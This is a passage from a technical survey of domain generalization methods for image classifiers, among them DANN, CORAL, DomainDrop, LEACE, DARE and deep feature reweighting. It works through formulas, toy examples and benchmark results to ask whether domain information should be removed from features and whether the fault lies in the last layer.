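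$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta,\qquad \gamma=\lambda\,\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(x'),\qquad \beta=\lambda\,\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu(x'),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions and $\lambda$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. The fraction strips the map of its own mean and spread, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ give it a blend of both images' values. The spatial pattern stays the same. A network that trains on such blends meets many more styles than the training images contain.

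If two numbers per channel capture much of the style, a network can change the style without changing the shapes. This gives some support to the idea that early layers hold class and domain attributes separately. Changing those numbers would not remove the grass behind a cat, because the grass is part of the spatial pattern.

Guo and colleagues found that MixStyle reduced the spread between domains by less than 3% in each of the first three stages but by about 9% in the last. The early layers responded to style almost as strongly as before, which suggests that MixStyle works by training the later layers to depend less on style.

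Li and colleagues, who built PACS, looked at the network's weights instead of its outputs. They trained an AlexNet in which each layer's weights combine a common part with a domain-specific part. For each layer, they counted how many independent sets of weights they needed to reconstruct the weights for all domains. With three training domains, the count runs from one (full sharing) to three (no sharing). The domains shared heavily in the first three convolutional layers and little in the three fully connected layers at the end. In the two layers in between, the amount of sharing depended on the training domains. With sketches held out, the remaining domains could share more of the fifth layer.

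This result fits the view that the problem is in the late layers, but it doesn't contradict the evidence on style, because a filter used for both photographs and sketches can still respond much more strongly to one of them. The initial weights may also have contributed to the result. Li and colleagues built the shared model from networks with ImageNet weights, and early layers that change little in later training would look heavily shared.

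None of these experiments measured how the class and the domain combine in a layer. If linear probes can read both from the same features, the two are at worst linearly mixed, and a new final classifier can separate them. The middle blocks, where the domain is easiest to read on PACS, could therefore be less entangled than the last ones. The domain is harder to read after the middle blocks, which could mean that the network discards it or combines it with the class nonlinearly. Finding out which would require training linear and nonlinear probes for both attributes on the same layer.

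### Whether readable domain information does harm

Zhu and colleagues compared training methods and mostly found that networks with more information about the domain did better on unseen domains, which suggests that this information is not harmful in itself. On PACS, the correlation between a probe's accuracy at predicting the domain and the network's accuracy on the unseen domain was 0.97 at the fourth of six probes and 0.66 at the last-layer features.

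These correlations are weak evidence that domain information helps. On VLCS, where the correlation at the last layer was 0.87, the comparison included methods that had partly failed, such as one with 44% accuracy when ERM reached 74%. A network that has learned little has probably lost both class and domain information, which alone produces a positive correlation. Within single training methods, the correlations on VLCS were mostly negative, but each is based on only a few held-out domains.

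Guo and colleagues made a more direct comparison by measuring the distance between the average channel activations of the training domains and those of the held-out domain in PACS. They did this for ResNet-18 networks trained in several ways. The methods included RSC, which mutes the most predictive parts of the feature maps, FACT, which uses a Fourier-based method to diversify the training data, and PLACE, which drops channels at random.

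| Method | Distance between training and held-out domains (×10) | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.25 | 81.00% |
| FACT | 7.27 | 84.51% |
| RSC | 7.20 | 85.15% |
| MixStyle | 6.23 | 83.70% |
| PLACE | 6.17 | 84.51% |
| DomainDrop | 4.09 | 86.66% |

DomainDrop has the smallest distance and the highest accuracy. But FACT and RSC gained 3.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy with almost no change in the distance. The comparison is rough, since most of the accuracies presumably come from each method's own paper. Still, it suggests that a network can improve on unseen domains without its features becoming much more alike across domains.

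### Training against a domain classifier

The best-known way to remove domain information is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, designed it for domain adaptation with labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain. The network has a feature extractor with weights $\theta_f$, a label predictor with weights $\theta_y$ and a domain classifier with weights $\theta_d$. The objective is

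$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L_y^i-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L_d^i+\frac1{n'}\sum_{i=n+1}^{N}\mathcal L_d^i\right).$$

The first sum is the average class loss on the $n$ source images. The bracket contains the average domain loss on the source images and on the $n'$ target images, with $N = n + n'$. Training looks for weights $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ that minimize $E$ and weights $\theta_d$ that maximize it. At each step, with learning rate $\mu$:

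1. The label predictor changes $\theta_y$ to reduce the class loss.
2. The domain classifier changes $\theta_d$ to reduce the domain loss, so it gets better at recognizing domains.
3. The feature extractor changes its weights to reduce the class loss and increase the domain loss:

$$\theta_f^{\text{new}} = \theta_f-\mu\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\mathcal L_y^i+\mu\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\mathcal L_d^i .$$

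For example, suppose that for some weight the gradient of the class loss is 0.1, the gradient of the domain loss is 0.4, and $\lambda=1$. The weight then changes by $-0.1\mu+0.4\mu=0.3\mu$, so it increases. Reducing both losses together would have decreased it.

Ganin and colleagues implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features through unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-1$ during backpropagation, so standard training software can run all three updates at once.

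"Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks" illustrates the method with two interlocking half-moons of 150 points each, one per class. The target data are generated the same way but rotated by 35 degrees and unlabeled. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source points correctly but misclassified some target points, while a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of the same size classified both sets correctly. In domain generalization there are no target images, so the domain classifier learns to distinguish the training domains from each other. This does not guarantee that the features of an unseen domain will match those of the training domains.

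*Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) attaches a domain classifier to every feature map, using more complex classifiers in deeper layers. This responds to the finding that the domain can be predicted from features throughout the network.

A domain classifier's failure does not prove that the domain information is gone. On RotatedMNIST, Zhu and colleagues trained new probes on networks from two methods with almost the same accuracy on unseen angles. The probe of the last hidden layer identified the training angle 55% of the time for CDANN, an adversarial method that takes the class into account, and 26% of the time for CORAL, which uses no adversary. Guessing among the five training angles would be correct 20% of the time.

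Adversarial training can also be fragile. With default settings, DANN averaged 21% on PACS in the same experiments and CDANN 18%, compared with 83% for ERM and about 14% for guessing among the seven classes. These results show that a poor balance between the two losses can destroy the class information as well, but they don't show how well a tuned DANN would do.

### Matching means and covariances

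CORAL, short for correlation alignment, replaces the adversary with a penalty on differences in simple statistics. Sun and Saenko (2016) introduced the version for deep networks in *Deep CORAL*. For each pair of domains, one computes the covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ of the last-layer features and adds a penalty proportional to

$$\|C_1-C_2\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Versions for domain generalization also penalize the squared difference between the mean vectors. Each training step then reduces the class loss plus a multiple of this penalty. Since there is no opponent to train, the procedure is simpler than DANN.

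Two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability in photographs. In sketches it is zero half of the time, and otherwise $+\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ with equal probability. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both domains, so the CORAL penalty is zero. But the domains have no values in common, so a nonlinear probe could identify the domain every time. A low score for a linear probe after CORAL therefore does not prove that the network has lost the domain information.

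### Dropping domain-sensitive channels

DomainDrop removes whole channels during training. In each iteration, Guo and colleagues pick one of the four stages at random and proceed as follows:

1. They average each channel over all positions and feed the averages to a domain discriminator.
2. They score each channel by multiplying its average by the discriminator's weight for the image's true domain. A high score means that the channel contributes strongly to recognizing the domain.
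3. They set a third of the channels to zero, choosing at random but favouring high scores.
4. They do this twice for each image and add a loss that penalizes differences between the two class predictions.

All channels remain active at test time. On PACS with ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 81.00% to 86.66%. More than half of the total gain across the four test domains came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 71.67% to 84.83%.

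Dropping channels in only one stage gave 84.15%, 84.24%, 84.27% and 83.72% from the first stage to the fourth. If the last convolutional blocks were the main source of the problem, dropping channels in the fourth stage should have helped most, but it gave the lowest result. Although these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, they give no sign that the last stage matters more than the others. Dropping channels in all four stages worked best.

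It is less clear that the gain comes from removing domain information. PLACE, which drops channels without regard to the domain, reached 84.51%, so dropping any channels may account for much of the improvement. Guo and colleagues also place a gradient reversal layer in front of each discriminator. They say it is meant to cut off the discriminator's gradients, but they give it a weight of 0.25, and a gradient reversal layer as Ganin and colleagues define it would reverse the gradients. If theirs does too, DomainDrop includes some adversarial training, and the experiments do not separate its effect from the effect of dropping channels.

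### When perfect removal increases the error

Making features identical across domains can make accurate classification impossible. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove this for two classes whose proportions differ between domains. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the error rates on the source and the target, $\delta_Y$ the distance between the two domains' label distributions and $\delta_Z$ the distance between their feature distributions. If $\delta_Y$ is at least as large as $\delta_Z$, then

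$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(\delta_Y-\delta_Z)^2.$$

Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Removing all domain information makes $\delta_Z$ zero, so the bound then depends only on how much the class proportions differ.

Suppose 90% of the photographs show cats and 10% show dogs, and the proportions are reversed for sketches. The squared distance between the label distributions is about 0.53, so if the features have the same distribution in both domains, the error rates on photographs and sketches must add up to at least 0.27.

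A direct argument gives the stronger result that, if the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier's error rates on photographs and sketches sum to at least 0.8. The classifier predicts "cat" equally often in both domains, but cats appear in 90% of the photographs and only 10% of the sketches. If it is always right on photographs, it therefore predicts "cat" for 90% of the sketches and is wrong on at least 80% of them. Predicting "cat" less often only moves errors from sketches to photographs.

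*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match overall feature distributions while minimizing source error are fundamentally flawed when class proportions differ. Matching features separately within each class avoids this, because the overall distributions can then differ as much as the class proportions do. This requires labels in every domain. Domain generalization has them for the training domains, but domain adaptation usually lacks them for the target.

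Removing the difference between domains can do harm even when their class proportions are equal. In another example by Zhao and colleagues, the source consists of numbers between $-1$ and $0$, and those above $-\frac12$ belong to class 1. The target consists of numbers between $1$ and $2$, and those below $\frac32$ belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns everything between $-\frac12$ and $\frac32$ to class 1 is always right. Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number gives both domains the same distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, but the upper half is class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. Every classifier's source and target error rates then add up to exactly 1. The theorem gives a bound of zero here, so it understates the possible damage.

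Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four pairs of digit data sets with different class proportions. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, even as accuracy on the source training images kept improving. The decline would make sense if matching the domains more closely began to remove class information, although other problems with adversarial training could produce the same curve.

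### The comparison with tuned ERM

Many reported gains over ERM shrank or vanished once researchers tuned ERM properly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) with DomainBed, a test bed of seven data sets that gives every method the same network and tuning effort. None of the specialized methods, including DANN and CORAL, beat carefully tuned ERM by more than about one point on average.

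The results that Guo and colleagues report for ResNet-50 on PACS show how much depends on the baseline:

| Method | Comparison with earlier papers | DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 81.15% | 85.5% |
| RSC | 87.83% | 85.2% |
| DomainDrop | 89.51% | 87.9% |

RSC beats ordinary training by 6.7 points in the first column but is slightly worse in the second. DomainDrop's advantage falls from 8.4 points to 2.4.

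By 2023, however, several methods outperformed tuned ERM. Guo and colleagues list an average accuracy over five DomainBed data sets of 63.3% for ERM and 66.5% for DomainDrop. The gain was largest, at 5.4 points, on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs whose domains are camera locations. Another method, MIRO, averaged 65.9% by keeping the network's features close to those of a pretrained model. MIRO doesn't try to remove domain information, so these improvements do not show that better generalization depends on removing it.

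### Exact linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, gives a formula for removing from the features everything that a linear model can learn about the domain. It makes the average feature vector the same in every domain, with the smallest possible average squared change to the features. When these averages are equal, no linear model trained with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, can predict the domain better than by always giving the domains' overall frequencies.

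In the example with cats and dogs, the features $(y+d,\; y-d)$ mix the animal $y$ and the ground $d$ linearly. If $y$ and $d$ are independent, erasing the ground leaves $(y,\, y)$, and the class is as easy to read as before.

Now suppose that the animal and the ground match in 95% of the images, as in Waterbirds, with equal numbers of cats and dogs. Their correlation is then 0.9, and erasure leaves two copies of $y-0.9d$:

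| Image | Share of images | Value after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Cat on grass | 47.5% | 0.1 |
| Cat on snow | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| Dog on grass | 2.5% | −1.9 |
| Dog on snow | 47.5% | −0.1 |

The average on grass is $0.95\times0.1+0.05\times(-1.9)=0$, and the average on snow is also zero, so the condition holds. The sign still always gives the correct animal, but for 95% of the images the two classes are now only 0.2 apart, so a little noise in the features would cause errors. If animal and ground always matched, all the values would be zero and the class would be lost.

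The information about the ground is still there. Each of the four values occurs on only one kind of ground, so a nonlinear probe could identify the ground every time. Even the sign alone matches the ground in 95% of the images, because any feature that identifies the animal also predicts the animal's usual ground. If the features had exactly the same distribution on grass and on snow, no classifier using them could be right about the animal in more than 55% of the images, by the same direct argument as for photographs and sketches.

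Developers who have domain labels can use a formula to erase linear information about the training domains from the last-layer features, so the claim that domain features are hard to remove needs qualifying. It can be hard to remove domain information without losing class information, and the correlation between class and domain in the training data limits how far this is possible at any layer.

### Keeping domain-specific features

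Some researchers argue that networks should keep domain-specific features because they can help with prediction. With the features $(yd,\, d)$ from the earlier example, a classifier needs both numbers to recognize the animal, so removing $d$ would destroy the class information. Similarly, dense tissue is bright on a normal X-ray and dark on an inverted one, so a classifier must detect whether the image is inverted.

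Chattopadhyay, Balaji and Hoffman pursue this idea in *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance for In and Out of Domain Generalization* (2020). Their method learns a mask for each training domain that selects which features to use for that domain, and encourages the masks to differ. According to Guo and colleagues, it reached 81.46% on PACS with ResNet-18, barely more than the 81.00% of ordinary training. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on sketches but fell by 2 points on photographs. Guo and colleagues suggest that features specific to the training domains may not be useful in the unseen domain. Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, also use both domain-invariant and domain-specific representations for prediction, learning the two separately.

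*Domain Generalization with Domain-Specific Aggregation Modules* (D'Innocente and Caputo, 2018) gives each training domain its own branch. All images pass through a shared network, and each branch combines outputs from several of that network's layers. During training, each branch receives images from only its own domain. For an image from an unseen domain, the method adds up the class scores of all branches.

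With ResNet-18 on PACS, this raised average accuracy from 79.55% to 80.72%. Accuracy rose 8.6 points on sketches but fell 3.5 points on cartoons. On Office-Home, the average rose from 59.81% to 60.77%. The branches also add parameters and give the classifier access to earlier layers, so the gains may not come from keeping the domains apart.

D'Innocente and Caputo then trained support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, on features from the shared network, from the branches and from both together. The shared features gave 81.54% accuracy on PACS, the branch features 81.55% and the combination 81.54%, so the domain-specific branches added nothing this classifier could use. A support vector machine trained on the ordinary network's last-layer features reached 80.56%, almost as high as the full method with its separate branches.

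## The case that last-layer features are good enough

D'Innocente and Caputo's support vector machine learned only from the training domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested how much better a linear classifier does when it also learns from the domain it will be tested on. If that classifier did well, the features would be adequate and the problem would lie in the final classifier's weights, but if it still did badly, the features would be at fault.

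Let $\varepsilon_T(w)$ be the error on the test domain $T$ of a linear classifier with weights $w$ on frozen features. Let $\hat w$ be the weights that ordinary training produces and $w^*$ the best possible weights for $T$. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(\hat w) \;=\; \varepsilon_T(w^*) \;+\; \big[\varepsilon_T(\hat w)-\varepsilon_T(w^*)\big].$$

The first term measures the features, since no linear classifier can avoid it, and the bracket measures the choice of weights. The features are readable if the first term is small. A good classifier is findable if developers can also make the bracket small with the data they have. Features can be readable even when no good classifier is findable, and much of the disagreement about last-layer features comes from this difference.

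### Fitting the final classifier with the test domain included

Rosenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM on all domains but one, using the data sets and settings of DomainBed. They then froze the network and fitted a new final classifier by logistic regression on images from all the domains, including the held-out one. They call this "cheating" because domain generalization doesn't allow training on the held-out domain. They split every domain into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so no image was used for both. For comparison, they also trained the whole network on all domains.

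The new classifier scored roughly 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the best results of the time, which came from heavily regularized ERM. It usually did about as well as the network trained end to end on all domains, and sometimes better, though it was about 5 points worse on a few domains. This gap may overstate what the features lack, because a nonlinear classifier on the same features could do better.

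A linear classifier with enough inputs could fit almost anything, whatever the inputs are, so the result might only reflect the number of features, which is 2,048 in a ResNet-50. To check this, Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the test with the pretrained network, before any training on the benchmark's domains. It has just as many features, but access to the test domain did not ensure good accuracy. Training on photographs, paintings and cartoons of dogs must therefore have made sketches of dogs easier to classify too. The number of features still matters somewhat. When the researchers narrowed the last layer, accuracy mostly fell, and with a much narrower layer the advantage over ordinary ERM shrank, though the overall pattern remained.

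They also conclude that a small amount of data from the test domain would be enough to refit the classifier. This goes beyond the experiment, in which the classifier apparently had access to 80% of the test domain.

### Looking for the weights without the test domain

DARE (domain-adjusted regression) is their attempt to find better weights using only the training domains. It treats each domain as a different transformation of the same underlying features. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 4 in photographs and 1 in sketches. With a single weight for both, differences in this feature typically change the class score four times as much in photographs as in sketches. Dividing the feature by its standard deviation in each domain removes this discrepancy. Whitening does the same for all features at once and also removes the correlations between them.

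The method has four steps:

1. For each training domain $e$, compute the mean $\mu_e$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$ of the frozen features.
2. Multiply the features of each domain by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$, so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
3. Fit a single weight matrix $\beta$ to the adjusted features of all domains, under a constraint on the domain means.
4. For images from a new domain, use the average of the training domains' adjustments.

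With $k$ classes and the logistic loss $\ell$, the third step is

$$\min_\beta \sum_{e} \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\ell(\beta^{\top}\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\;y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^{\top}\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf 1\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires the average feature vector of each domain to get the same score for every class. Adding the same number to all class scores does not change the softmax probabilities, so a domain's mean then has no effect on predictions for that domain. This removes the need to know the new domain's mean. Accuracy was much worse when Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated that mean from the training domains.

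The drawback is that the classifier cannot use any direction in which the means of the training domains differ. If cats are more common in one domain than in another, part of the difference between the means comes from the class itself, and DARE discards that part too.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE has the lowest possible worst-case error over a certain set of test domains. Within an overall limit on the mean, these domains can shift freely in directions where the training means already vary, but only by a limited amount in new directions. The proof assumes that the frozen features are a linear transformation of the true underlying ones, so it takes for granted that ERM features are adequate. In their model, DARE also needs as many training domains as there are directions in which the domain means vary, or fewer if a few directions account for most of the variation, and PACS has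 three training domains for 2,048 features.

The following averages come from their accuracies on each held-out domain. All methods use the same frozen features. DomainNet is a much larger data set with six domains.

| Data set | ERM | ERM with larger domains weighted down | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
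| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

DARE gains at most about 3 points over ERM, whereas access to the test domain brought 10 to 15. The baselines differ, so these gains aren't directly comparable, but DARE evidently missed most of the possible improvement. A good classifier was still hard to find, even though the features contained the information it needed.

Whitening made the domains more alike on VLCS, raising the cosine similarity between the best classifiers for separate domains from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72, but accuracy did not improve. On PACS, the average adjustment fitted paintings, cartoons and photographs well, with relative errors of at most 0.05, but its error for sketches was 0.22. Sketches differ most from the other domains, so the average adjustment was least accurate where a good one would be most useful.

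Two older methods, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and group DRO, also did better than ERM on most of the held-out domains when used to fit only the final classifier. IRM looks for features on which one classifier is best in every domain, and group DRO reduces the loss on the group or domain where the model does worst. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that both did far worse than ERM on some DomainNet domains when used to train whole networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that when such methods work, it is probably by improving the final classifier. Their own tests weaken this inference for IRM, because its accuracy seemed to fall as they strengthened its penalty. They attribute most of IRM's gain to giving the domains equal weight, which the method in the middle column of the table does without IRM.

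### Birds on a grey background

Kirichenko and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis for subpopulation shift. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
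|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training images included no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. On images with the backgrounds removed, it recognized birds nearly as well as a network trained on images of birds alone. It still used its original final classifier, so the classifier already gave weight to the bird, but the background outweighed it on ordinary images.

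The network in the last row trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned to associate water with waterbirds. It still scored 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the 73.8% of the network trained with the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds must have lowered its accuracy in some other way. Low worst-group accuracy therefore does not prove that a network has learned a shortcut, although it is usually read that way.

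Backgrounds are also not especially easy for networks to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, making the background the target and the bird the misleading attribute, and got similar results. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

They also found that the class score for an image was close to the sum of two other scores, one for the bird alone and one for the background alone. This is what a classifier would produce if it added separate evidence about the animal $y$ and the ground $d$. It does not fit a feature like $yd$, where the effect of the animal changes sign with the ground. Waterbirds networks may mix birds and backgrounds linearly, but there is little sign here of the worse kinds of entanglement.

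Waterbirds is a favourable case, though, because a pasted bird and its background occupy separate regions and do not affect each other's appearance. The style of a sketch has no region of its own, so there is no obvious way to split the score into a sum of two.

### Dominoes

Removing the misleading part of an image is an imperfect test, because a network can treat the empty space as a cue. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also fitted new classifiers to the last-layer features, using three data sets called Dominoes. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half is harder to classify, and shows a 7 or a 9 in one data set, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. The bottom half always determines the label, and the digit on top agrees with that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

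They trained a ResNet-20 on each version from random weights, so ImageNet pretraining could not have helped. They then froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to its features, using images in which every combination of top and bottom was equally common.

On all three data sets, with correlations of 95% and 99%, the new classifiers almost matched networks trained and tested without the digit on top. With a correlation of 100%, the original networks relied entirely on the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Refitting the final classifier still gave high accuracy for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes, but it failed for cars and trucks.

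Success at 100% is surprising, since a network can then fit the labels without learning anything about the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether features learned for the top digit could explain it. They trained networks on the top half alone and refitted the final classifier on complete Dominoes images. This gave 92.5% for the 7s and 9s, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. Features that distinguish a 0 from a 1 evidently also work for other simple shapes.

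At 100% correlation, the networks trained on complete images clearly beat this control only on the 7s and 9s, with 99% accuracy against 92%. On the clothes, they did about as well as the control networks, which had never trained on pictures of clothing, so their high accuracy is not evidence that they had learned what coats and dresses look like. On cars and trucks, their accuracy was about as low as the control's 61.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Whether training suppressed these features or never produced them, a new linear classifier could not recover them.

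In Kirichenko and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer fell gradually as the colour correlation strengthened. It was 93.8% at a correlation of 80%, 91.6% at 95%, 80.4% at 99.5% and 77.3% at 100%. In the last two cases ERM scored zero, so refitting helped greatly, but it still fell 14 to 17 points short of a network trained without the correlation. Some of the information is therefore missing from the features, at least in linear form.

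### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, turns this probe into a method. Its steps are:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data, with no group labels.
2. Discard the final classifier and compute the last-layer features $z_i$ of a separate set of images with group labels.
3. Keep all the images of the smallest group in that set and draw equally many at random from each of the other groups.
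4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a logistic regression.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

For two classes, with $y_i=\pm1$ and $m$ images, the fit in the fourth step minimizes

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

The last term is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which drives many weights to exactly zero. It helps because the balanced set is small, with about 500 images for 2,048 features on Waterbirds. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

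| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Refit on balanced images that the network had trained on | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Refit after training the network without minority groups | 89.9% | 89.0% |

DFR matches group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. But DFR lowers average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. This is expected, because the shortcut helps on the majority groups.

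The last two rows show that the images used for the refit should be new to the network. In its first stage, a network fits the few minority images in its training set, and their features then differ from those of minority images it hasn't seen. A classifier fitted to the features of the training images therefore faces a distribution shift at test time. On CelebA, networks trained without blond men gave better results than networks trained with them, because the images of blond men were still new to the network when the classifier learned from them.

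Kirichenko and colleagues also tried resetting and retraining more than the final classifier on the balanced validation images. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 93.1% when they retrained only the final classifier, 90.7% when they also retrained the last residual block, and 35.6% when they retrained the whole network. The corresponding figures on CelebA were 88.3%, 83.0% and 77.8%. A few hundred images are enough to fit a linear classifier but far too few to train a ResNet-50, so these results support retraining only the final classifier as a convenient choice. They do not show whether the earlier layers contain more useful information, which Uselis and Oh tested by fitting classifiers directly to those layers.

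Much of DFR's success on Waterbirds comes from ImageNet pretraining. DFR reached 53.9% with a network trained from random weights, but 88.7% with ImageNet features that were never trained on Waterbirds. CelebA is better evidence about what ERM learns from data with a spurious correlation, because training from random weights gave 85.0% after the refit, while ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%.

### What makes the features better or worse

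Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to assess the features of many networks separately from their last-layer weights. They refitted each network's classifier and measured the worst-group accuracy it could reach.

Measured this way, methods designed for robustness hardly improved the features. On Waterbirds, the refit raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across four image and two text data sets, no robustness method improved on ERM by more than 1 to 2 points once both had new classifiers. The best group DRO networks gained nothing from a refit, so their final classifiers must already have been close to optimal. This is good evidence that the final classifier is the weak part, at least under subpopulation shift.

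The choice of network and its pretraining made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. On all but the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after the refit rose roughly in line with ordinary accuracy on the training distribution. They found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. ConvNext, a large convolutional network, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after plain ERM training and a refit.

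Regularization mostly affected the weights of the final classifier. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it. But some kinds of data augmentation damaged the features. Blending pairs of satellite images lowered accuracy after the refit from 42% to 30%. Erasing random image blocks hurt performance on Waterbirds, perhaps because a block is more likely to completely cover a small bird than its background.

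They also measured how well a linear classifier could decode the spurious attribute. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode during training in many networks, even though it predicts hair colour in the training data. Waterbirds and the satellite images showed no consistent trend. Training on correlated data therefore doesn't seem to steadily add information about the spurious attribute to the last layer.

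Two results from Izmailov and colleagues qualify the claim that last-layer features are good enough. A ConvNext pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection whose classes include many of the species in Waterbirds, scored 94.0% on Waterbirds without training on it and 94.3% after, so they conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning. On the satellite images, which show 62 kinds of land use, their best network reached a worst-region accuracy of 50.6%. It beat the previous record of 47.6% but still misclassified about half of the images from that region, so features as good as any other method's can still be inadequate for the task.

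### Where the information for the refit comes from

All of these refits use images that show the shift, either from the test domain or of birds on the wrong backgrounds. The refits show that the features are readable, but the information about which features to trust comes from the extra images.

Some evidence seemed to suggest that a good classifier could be found without the extra information. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the retraining images had the same group imbalance as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for an explanation.

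Experiments did not support their first idea, which was based on neural collapse, a tendency of long training to pull the features of all training images in a class together at a single point. Majority groups would dominate these points and bias the final classifier. The features of new images would not be collapsed, so a classifier fitted to them could separate the classes by a wide margin and ignore the spurious attribute. In the experiments, however, neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on any of four data sets, and retrained classifiers approached the widest margin extremely slowly.

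The balance between groups explained the results much better. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the refit images had the same group balance as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the refit images were better balanced. Hill and colleagues also compared retrained networks with ERM networks that had the same amount of data and the same group balance. The two worst-group accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on a data set of online comments.

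Balance can enter a method without anyone labelling the groups. Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2023, refits the final classifier on held-out images from the training distribution, with a weight for each image proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for class size, and $\gamma$ is a hyperparameter. With $\gamma=4$, an image with $\hat p_i=0.1$ gets about 30 times the weight of an image of the same class with $\hat p_i=0.95$. ERM tends to fail on minority groups, so the formula raises their weight. Hill and colleagues call this implicit group-balancing and credit it with most of the method's gain.

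The method still needs some minority images in the held-out set. In domain generalization, developers have no images from the unseen domain, and reweighting photographs can't supply sketches. They can only make an assumption about how domains differ, as DARE does. The results therefore strongly support the case for last-layer features under subpopulation shift, which developers can often solve with a few hundred labelled images, but support it much less for unseen domains.

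### When suitable images are available and refitting still falls short

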